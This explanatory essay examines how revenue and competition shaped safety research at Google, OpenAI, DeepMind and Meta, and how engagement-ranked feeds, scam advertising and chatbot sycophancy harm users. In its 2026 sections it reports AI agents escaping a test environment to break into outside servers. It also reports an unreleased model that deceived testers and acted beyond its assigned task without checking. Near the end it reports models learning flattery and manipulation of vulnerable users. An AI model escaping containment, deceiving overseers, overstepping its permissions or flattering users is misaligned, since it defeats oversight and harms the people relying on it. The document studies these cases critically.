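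The embargo seems to have had more to do with competition than with advertising. OpenAI sold no advertisements in 2023, yet it published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. Google depended on advertising just as much in 2017, when it let its researchers publish the transformer. By the time of the embargo, however, a rival was using Google's published ideas to compete with it.

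DeepMind also changed what its scientists worked on. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that over about a year the laboratory moved most of the scientists who wrote the main AlphaFold paper to other projects. Some went to work related to Gemini, but others went to genomics, enzyme design or nuclear fusion, so the shift was only partly away from science. Of the paper's 29 authors, 13 have now left DeepMind. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 expected a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

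Zeki Data, which supplied Nolan's figures, suggests that the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. DeepMind's share of the research and engineering hires that Zeki tracked across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. However, 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the latest year went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, which are also secretive. Many of these people probably cared more about higher pay and shares in companies about to go public than about freedom to publish.

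### OpenAI's economists

At OpenAI, the dispute was about research on jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left the company in September 2025 with a farewell message describing a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Wired, citing four sources, reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy, and that at least one other member of his team had left. OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

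According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Aaron Chatterji, the OpenAI chief economist who runs its economic research, reports to Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, who is known for handling political crises for Bill Clinton. This arrangement is a reason for concern even if Lehane never interferes, because economists whose work goes to the person in charge of the company's reputation can guess which results will be welcome. Under Chatterji, the team reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

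Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, complained before Cunningham did. He left in October 2024 and said the limits on publishing had "become too much". OpenAI disbanded his team, according to Fortune (2024).

It is hard to judge how much OpenAI suppressed, because no withheld paper has come out. The company did publish some substantial work, including a study of how people use ChatGPT that Cunningham co-wrote, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. Cunningham now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. If the allegations are true, they describe self-censorship by a company that was then funded by subscriptions, business customers and investors. Any company selling AI to employers has a motive to play down job losses. Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years shows that this motive can be resisted, although a cynic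 would say he was also advertising how capable his products were.

### What the advertising companies gave away

Google and Facebook also paid for much of the research and software that other AI researchers rely on, including those who study the harm AI does. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, which Google had described in full. In 2017 Facebook released PyTorch, a free toolkit for building neural networks, and in 2022 it handed PyTorch to an independent foundation. Academics can use it to audit Facebook's algorithms, if they can get the data. Sherwood News reports that more than two million researchers in 190 countries have used Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2.

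These gifts also benefited the companies. Publishing attracts researchers who want other people to read their work, and outsiders improve free software at no cost to the company. Free tools can also influence what researchers study. PyTorch made deep learning much easier, and students will often choose a method with excellent free tools over one without them.

But advertising may well have made it easier for Meta to release its models openly. In July 2024 Zuckerberg defended giving away the Llama models by explaining that Meta, unlike some competitors, did not make its money by selling access to AI. Meta earns 98% of its revenue from advertising, so it can let anyone download its models and lose very few sales, while OpenAI and Anthropic would be giving away their main product. The critics may therefore have advertising's effect on openness backwards, at least while the company feels secure.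 A year later, as Meta was spending heavily to catch up with its rivals, Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be careful about what it released openly.

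## What happens to safety work when it competes with revenue?

A company that holds back an awkward paper saves itself embarrassment. Other safety work costs money directly, because it uses computers that could serve customers or delays a product. Suppose a safety team wants 1,000 chips for a week. At $2 an hour per chip, the company could rent them out for $336,000 instead. The finance department sees that cost at once, but it may never see the benefit if the work prevents an accident.

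Testing comes last, so when a release date is fixed, every earlier delay leaves less time for it. OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests into about a week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful. Nobody has shown that longer tests would have changed the decision to release the model.

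The people who run such tests can rarely stop a launch. They report to executives who also answer for sales, and if the executives ignore them, they can only tell someone outside the company. At OpenAI, doing so could cost them money. In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known, and OpenAI dropped the terms.

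A month later, current and former staff of OpenAI and DeepMind published an open letter asking companies not to punish people who disclose risks after internal channels fail. The letter said AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories offered few details. Outsiders had no way to tell whether the signatories were held back by confidentiality agreements or were exaggerating.

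### Google's council and its sensitive topics

In March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

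Revenue had little to do with Google's decision to drop the council. Google wanted members with varied politics, and whether James was a bad choice or a brave one depends on one's view of her. It abandoned the council when the row became embarrassing. The loss to safety was also small, since the council would have met four times that year and could only have given advice.

Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review that year for its researchers' papers on "sensitive topics", which included face analysis, the oil industry, location data and systems that recommend content. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public-relations staff before starting work on some of these subjects. A senior manager told researchers who had written a paper on recommendation systems like YouTube's to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't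 hide from the real challenges.

Reuters compared a draft of that paper with the published version. The draft included concerns that recommendation systems could spread disinformation and contribute to political polarisation. The published version said the systems could promote accurate information and diverse content, and it no longer credited any Google researchers. Reuters couldn't establish why. But advertising is a more plausible cause here than in any other case at Google, because YouTube's recommendations keep people watching its advertisements.

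### The paper on large language models

Gebru and Mitchell led Google's team on the ethics of AI. In 2020 they and five others, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which asked whether language models had become too big. They made four main arguments:

- Training ever larger models uses a lot of energy, and the people whom climate change hurts most are the least likely to benefit from the models.
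- Text from the internet over-represents some groups. OpenAI had chosen the training data for its GPT-2 model by following links from Reddit, whose American users were about two-thirds men. Developers were collecting far more text than anyone could check or document.
- Researchers were putting effort into bigger models that they could have put into other approaches to language.
- The models produce fluent text by recombining patterns, without any intention to communicate, and readers supply the meaning themselves. People may therefore trust text that nobody stands behind. The title comes from this argument ("stochastic" means governed by chance).

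The paper recommended that developers weigh these costs before starting to build a model, and that they select and document their data instead of taking whatever was online. It did not call for a ban.

Google told its employees to withdraw the paper or take their names off it. Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline, when the rules required two weeks. He also said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google didn't tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed colleagues to say that their work on diversity at Google was pointless. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but she says it fired her.

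Dean had a point about the science. The paper cited an estimate that one unusually elaborate training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and Google researchers later calculated that the figure was 88 times too high. The argument that models only recombine patterns has also become harder to defend as they have improved. But these were reasons to revise the paper, and the conference's reviewers had accepted it. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that internal reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive disclosures but never for how well they covered the literature. If that was typical, Google applied a stricter standard to a paper that criticised the kind of model it had just built into its search engine.

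Mitchell then used software to search her own messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying she had moved confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company.

The paper came out in March 2021 with four of its seven authors named, one of them as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google's response made it far better known than silence would have. Olson told Keen On America that the researchers "did get the word out" and made people pay more attention to bias. Google failed to suppress the argument and lost the two people who had led the work. It most likely acted out of concern for its reputation and because of a bitter personnel dispute. Advertising may have given Google more to lose, since the company earns most of its money from search, but Microsoft would probably have disliked the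 paper too.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date", spread over those four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because the amount was fixed and OpenAI was growing quickly. By Friar's figures, the company used about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 figure. "Secured" may also have covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received, which would make the promise larger, though still a shrinking share of OpenAI's computing power.

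Even so, OpenAI reportedly didn't keep its promise. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about six people who knew the team's work, that the team never received close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

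Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do. That summer he said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This might be a bigger commitment than the original, but OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether it is. It also covers different work. Safety efforts across a company can include stopping a chatbot from insulting customers, which OpenAI would have to pay for anyway, whereas the Superalignment team was working on a problem that no customer needed solved yet.

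If the reports are right, this is a loss of safety-oriented work, but advertising did not cause it, because ChatGPT had no advertisements. The team was competing for chips with a very popular product and the next model.

### Warnings and dismissals in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Altman from twenty House Democrats. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

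That evidence is second-hand, but OpenAI has unintentionally supported the two employees. It said in October that its new monitors, when tested on a replay of the incident, flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers who build a monitor after an accident know what to look for, so the older tools might have done worse. Still, better monitoring was apparently possible, and this is the clearest case of a rushed model release making an accident more likely.

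OpenAI then brought in METR to investigate. METR's technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired him and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. Constantin adds that OpenAI had reportedly checked their phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside safety group.

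Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave their own account to the company's safety committees:

- Korbak said he had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation, and that building trust with outsiders required close communication.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it, accidentally opened a sensitive message, and told the executive within minutes.
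- Balesni was negotiating with other companies to keep models "monitorable", which means that people can read a model's written reasoning and look for signs of trouble. He said that senior executives knew about this work and that he took sensitive details out of documents before sharing them.

They also denied leaking a story about new OpenAI designs that would be harder to monitor. Balesni wrote on X that he believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

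Both accounts could be largely true. A company investigating a break-in has good reason to want a record of what its staff tell outsiders, and disappearing messages leave none. But a safety researcher who distrusts the company will tend to keep evidence or consult people elsewhere, as Mitchell did at Google, and confidentiality rules forbid both. An employer can then enforce a genuine rule and get rid of a critic at the same time. Without the investigation's findings, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have fired three salespeople for the same conduct.

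So far, the dismissals are therefore a dispute rather than a loss of safety. That would change if the remaining staff stopped talking to METR and similar groups, as the three fear. Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and the letter urged OpenAI not to use the firings as an excuse to break that promise.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

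Days before these dismissals, OpenAI had accepted a commercial cost for safety. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend, it deceived people more than earlier models had. It was also more likely to go beyond its assigned task without checking for instructions.

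According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the decision held back a model that OpenAI expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which is a large part of what customers pay for. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only that month and two other models the week before, so it still had plenty to sell. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) called the decision a delay, which probably describes its commercial effect better than "cancellation", because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

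Businesses also don't want an agent that lies to them and uses applications without permission. After the Hugging Face escape, another would have been a commercial disaster, so acting safely may also have protected revenue. Constantin also reports that OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. That pause looks more expensive and is better evidence that the company will give something up for safety.

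In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit but argues that a private company should not make such decisions alone. This worry is reasonable because the executives who held the model back in September could have released it, and the public would have known little about the test results.

### What advertising companies paid for

Advertising profits have paid for some very useful safety research. In 2016 Amodei, then at Google Brain, and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper turned vague fears about AI into questions engineers could test, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when it is rewarded only for cleaning.

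A year later, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI showed that a person could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip by watching pairs of short clips and choosing the better one. About 900 choices were enough, and nobody had to define a backflip. Companies now use descendants of this method to train chatbots. Mitchell and Gebru were also working at a large company, Google, when they and their colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that state what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Much of the industry adopted them.

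Most of this work helped Google or at least didn't threaten its products. Learning from human choices made chatbots both safer and pleasant enough to sell. An advertising company seems quite willing to pay for that kind of safety research. Like companies with other customers, it has more trouble accepting researchers' conclusions that a product is harmful or shouldn't exist.

### Sorting the cases by cause

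| Case | Most likely cause | Loss of safety, or a dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's advisory council, 2019 | Reputation | A small loss of advice |
| Google's paper on recommendation systems, 2020 | Reputation, probably with advertising income behind it | A loss, because readers got a rosier account |
| Gebru and Mitchell, 2020–21 | Reputation and personnel | A dispute over the paper, but a loss of two leaders |
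| The 20% promise, 2023–24 | Competition between labs | A loss, if the reports are right |
| Tests of GPT-4o, 2024 | Competition between labs | A rushed process, with no proven harm |
| Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Competition between labs | A loss |
| Dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | Personnel, though the three disagree | A dispute |

Advertising income plausibly caused only one of these losses, and the evidence for that is indirect. The worst cases for safety all come from OpenAI's race with its rivals. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its plan to advertise in ChatGPT, but she was warning about what might happen to users.

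Two other departures reported at about that time show that the source of revenue makes little difference. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed erotic content in ChatGPT, according to KFGO. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". At Anthropic, which has no advertisers, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of safeguards research. According to 10News, he wrote in his letter that it was difficult to make sure an organisation's principles truly guided its actions.

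### Whether to stay or leave

A safety researcher who loses an argument about a launch can stay and try to win the next one, or leave and tell people about the dispute. The DeepMind staff who resigned over military contracts faced the same choice.

The best argument for staying is that the important decisions depend on information and access that outsiders don't have. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because employees had tested it and executives listened to them. If those employees had resigned in protest a year earlier, people who were less worried might have written easier tests. Even after losing their jobs, Korbak and colleagues called researchers inside OpenAI "a frontline defense" and urged them to keep holding the company to its mission. But there is always another launch to influence, so a researcher could use this argument to justify staying forever. Anyone who takes it seriously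 should probably decide in advance what would make them leave.

The argument for leaving is strongest when the company is using the researcher's reputation but not their advice. Respected safety staff who stay silent make a company look more careful than it is. Their public warnings also carry less weight while they work there. Fortune reported that Brundage hoped to be more persuasive outside OpenAI because people often dismiss warnings from industry "as hype". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in which research on AGI's risks was appropriate to publish.

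Kokotajlo had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he believed this would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. His refusal helped make these agreements public, so his departure changed the company's behaviour in at least one way. In 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might escape human control, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had read it. Few employees of an AI company could have published it. But a person who leaves soon stops knowing what the newest models can do, and cannot protest by resigning again.

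Whether a safety researcher should leave an AI company may depend on the job. Someone who tests unreleased models loses most of their usefulness by leaving, while a policy or ethics researcher whose main work is publishing loses much less. Working for an outside evaluator such as METR gives some researchers access to the models without making the developer their employer, though the developer can still withdraw that access.

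## What does optimising for attention do to an AI system?

Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X) were using machine learning to choose what each person saw years before ChatGPT was released. Their feeds provide the longest record of how advertising income shapes an AI system that the public uses. Researchers have run large experiments on these feeds, and leaks and lawsuits have revealed more about Meta's reasoning than outsiders know about any chatbot company's.

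### From income to the ranking formula

A social network can show more advertisements to people who stay longer, so even a small increase in their time is valuable. If a user sees 30 advertisements a day and advertisers pay half a cent for each, the network earns 15 cents a day from that user, roughly what Meta earned from its average daily user in 2025. Keeping people 2% longer would add 0.3 cents a day for each user, or about $3.3 billion a year across three billion users, if prices held up. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in 2026 that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products because it makes no money from people who step away, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

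Nobody can look at a holiday photo and work out how many cents it will bring in. Engineers therefore train software to predict actions they can count, such as likes and comments, and give each action a weight. With only two kinds of action, a post's score for a particular user is:

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{like}} \times P(\text{like}) + w_{\text{comment}} \times P(\text{comment}),$$

where $P$ is the predicted chance that the user takes the action and $w$ is its weight. Suppose a like always counts for 1 point:

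| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 1 | Score if a comment counts 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's wedding photo | 30% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| An argument about immigration | 5% | 6% | 0.11 | 0.95 |

The wedding photo ranks first when a comment is worth less than 5 points, and the two posts tie at 5. Above 5, the argument ranks first, even though the user is six times as likely to like the photo. The engineers who raised the value of a comment may have wanted friends to talk to each other more, but the formula gives a furious comment as many points as a kind one.

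### Rewarding what can be counted

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why this kind of thing happens in ordinary jobs. Suppose a teacher has $T$ hours to divide between $m$ hours preparing pupils for tests, which the school can measure, and $u$ hours making them curious, which it can't. The two kinds of work are equally tiring. The school pays a wage $w$ plus a bonus $b$ for each hour's worth of better test results:

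$$\text{pay} = w + b\,m = w + b\,(T - u).$$

Every hour spent on curiosity now costs the teacher $b$, so a teacher who cares only about pay sets $u$ to zero, however small the bonus. With no bonus, the teacher loses nothing by dividing the time as the school asks. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a flat wage, even though a bonus would improve the results the employer can see.

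Teachers often care about their pupils and do some of the unpaid work anyway. A ranking formula gives zero weight to whatever its designers left out, so the problem is worse for software. People's regret over an hour of scrolling affects the ranking only when it changes something the company measures.

A company can try to measure harm as well as attention. Facebook asked users which posts were "bad for the world" and trained software to predict their answers and push such posts down the feed. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that the test worked but people opened Facebook less often, so the company chose a weaker version that didn't have this effect. This is about the most direct evidence there is of a company measuring a harm and still limiting the remedy to protect engagement.

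### Points for comments

In January 2018, Facebook substantially changed the weights it used to rank posts. Internal charts from late 2017 had shown that people were liking, commenting and resharing less, according to Rachel Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. In December 2017 the company planned a new measure, "meaningful social interactions". A like earned 1 point, a reshare 5 and a written comment 15 to 30, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents. Reaction emojis, including the angry face, counted five times as much as a like, Nieman Lab (2021) reported.

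Interactions rose, but so did complaints. Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments came from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled. The email appears in a Wall Street Journal report that the U.S. Congress (2021) reprinted. BuzzFeed was not neutral, since it had built its business on Facebook's traffic, but it was complaining that its own worst material was doing too well.

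Facebook's own researchers agreed with Peretti. They found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts "toward outrage and sensationalism", according to Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021). People who wrote for a living were adapting to the formula, as the software was. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* recounts that data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and found misinformation and violent content unusually common among reshared posts.

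Facebook replied that the change was meant to improve people's experience by favouring posts that start conversations, and that partisan divisions were older than its platform (Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). The first claim is partly credible, because Zuckerberg told investors in early 2018 that showing fewer viral videos had already cut time spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. A company that cared only about that quarter's advertising would be unlikely to do this. But a network on which friends have stopped talking will eventually lose its users, so the change also protected future income.

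Facebook later undid part of the change. By spring 2020 it had reduced the formula's effect on health and civic posts, and that September it cut the weight of the angry face to zero. The Washington Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and violence while their activity stayed the same. The extra weight had apparently brought Facebook no benefit, yet the company kept it for more than two years. That looks more like carelessness about side effects than a deliberate choice to anger the public for profit. Gizmodo, which published many of the leaked documents, called them an "unfiltered, if fragmented, look", so they may make Facebook seem better or worse than it was.

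### Experiments on the feed

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid a random group of American users about $100 to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 elections. Leaving freed about an hour a day and made people slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised views on political issues. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using Facebook over a fifth less than the control group.

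A larger team that included Allcott and Gentzkow repeated this before the 2020 election with about 35,000 users. Spending six weeks off Facebook, rather than one, improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.04. Meta ran a similar test in 2020. According to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and Meta ended the project. Meta says the method was flawed. It may have been, because the volunteers knew they had given up Facebook and could guess what the researchers expected, but the same is true of Allcott's experiments.

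These effects are small averages, and they come from the whole product, including posts about friends' bad news and other people's holidays. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers have to change only the feed. Andrew Guess and colleagues did this with Meta's cooperation in 2020, giving consenting users a chronological feed for three months. They reported in 2023 that these users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, the users saw less uncivil content but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes hardly changed. In a companion experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some 23,000 Facebook users and found no measurable effect on polarisation.

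Meta welcomed these results, but they are less reassuring than they look. Facebook was using emergency measures against misinformation around that election, so the ordinary feed in the experiment contained less of it than usual. Three months is also a short time to undo views that people may have formed over ten years. The experiments do show that ranking keeps people on the platform, which is the effect that matters most for income.

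In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues studied whether people want what Twitter's ranking shows them. They compared the posts it had chosen for about 800 users with the newest posts from the accounts those users followed. Among political posts, 62% of the ranked ones expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest, and 46% attacked the other side, compared with 38%. Users liked the ranked posts slightly more overall but liked the ranked political posts less. When the researchers reranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, the anger fell, but a drawback was that users also saw less from their political opponents.

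Recent experiments have found larger effects on attitudes. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days, which they could do without the company's permission. Showing people fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms warmed their feelings towards that party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more had the opposite effect. Piccardi and colleagues, who published the results in 2025, compared this to about three years of the usual change in American attitudes.

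Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for the earlier null results. In a 2023 experiment with nearly 5,000 American users of X, moving people from a chronological feed to the ranked one increased their engagement and shifted some of their political opinions to the right. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. If this is right, the 2020 studies switched the ranking off too late to measure its effect.

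Every network in these experiments sold advertisements, so the experiments don't show how a subscription-funded feed would behave. In another experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. An advertising company earns money from that use at the same rate as from the rest. A subscription company might also want habitual users because they tend to renew. Netflix started playing the next episode automatically in 2012, ten years before it carried advertisements.

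### Money from scams

Scam advertisements are much harder to blame on a general need for revenue, because only a company that sells advertising can earn money from them. A November 2025 Reuters report by Jeff Horwitz, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, described a cache of Meta's internal documents. Late in 2024 Meta had projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion clearly suspicious scam advertisements a day. These brought in about $7 billion a year.

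Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged other advertisers extra in its auctions if they seemed more likely than average to be fraudulent, which discouraged some of them and made the rest more profitable for Meta. Users who clicked on a scam were likely to see more, because Meta's personalisation software treated the click as a sign of interest. This is another example of the Holmström and Milgrom problem, and here the user may lose their savings. When Horwitz placed a test advertisement promising returns of 10% a week, Meta's AI tools offered to improve it with the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

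According to the documents, the team vetting suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk, so the team could have removed at most about 4% of those by value. One document said this income almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement.

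Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate advertisements. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. He described the 0.15% as a projection rather than a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. Meta had also set targets for reducing prohibited advertisements' share of its revenue from 10.1% in 2024 to 5.8% in 2027.

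Later articles in the series make those replies less persuasive. In 2024 a special team at Meta cut banned advertisements from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team after "follow-up from Zuck", according to a document, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. Meta also decided against checking the identity of every advertiser, which it thought would cost $2 billion and up to 4.8% of revenue. When Taiwan made such checks compulsory, scam advertisements fell there, but Meta's software showed many of the blocked ones to people in other countries instead.

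Zuckerberg was assuring investors at the time that the advertising business could pay for Meta's AI. Meta expected a tenth of its revenue to come from prohibited advertisements and was slow to give that revenue up, so it was using some of that money for whatever it built, although nobody can trace a particular dollar from a fraudster to a data centre.

### Addictive design in court

American law protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, so people suing social media companies have focused on design features such as autoplaying videos and endless feeds. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who became hooked as a child. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing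 jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). That same week a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe its apps were for young people (MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026)).

Juries have decided little about addictive design since then. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial, one of them after jury selection began. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November.

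The largest outcome was Meta's August settlement with most of the states, reached during a trial in Oakland. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the guaranteed payments at $12 billion, about 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Roughly $5 billion more depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to limit teenagers' use at night, hide like counts by default, and let teenagers choose a chronological feed, but the terms do not cover infinite scroll.

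Meta will extend the night-time block and tighten the daily limit only if its competitors do the same, presumably because it expects teenagers to move to TikTok otherwise. Competition for attention can therefore keep a harmful feature in place even when a company is willing to drop it.

The states had relied partly on Meta's own research. According to an internal slide that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta answered that the figure described girls who already had such issues, and that on the other 11 subjects in the survey, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Although surveys of this kind record what girls believe about Instagram's effect on them and don't measure the effect itself, the results were a warning, and Meta kept them private.

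### Flattery without advertisements

ChatGPT carried no advertisements in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Users posted conversations in which it praised ridiculous business ideas and congratulated someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery in check. Something similar happened when Facebook gave comments more weight. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so giving approval more weight trained the model to agree more. The update did well in automated tests and in trials with a small share of users. The model's behaviour seemed slightly off to some expert testers, but OpenAI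 had no specific test for flattery and released the update. The New York Times later reported that people in the trials had also been more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

The problem extended beyond OpenAI. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, had shown that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, and so do the models that companies train to imitate people's ratings. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. They found that even when only 2% of these users were easy to manipulate, a model could learn to manipulate them and treat everyone else normally, which a company would have trouble noticing from average ratings.

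Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to reconcile with the other person. They still rated the model's answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its model to increase ratings or repeat use could therefore train it to make people less willing to reconcile, without intending to.

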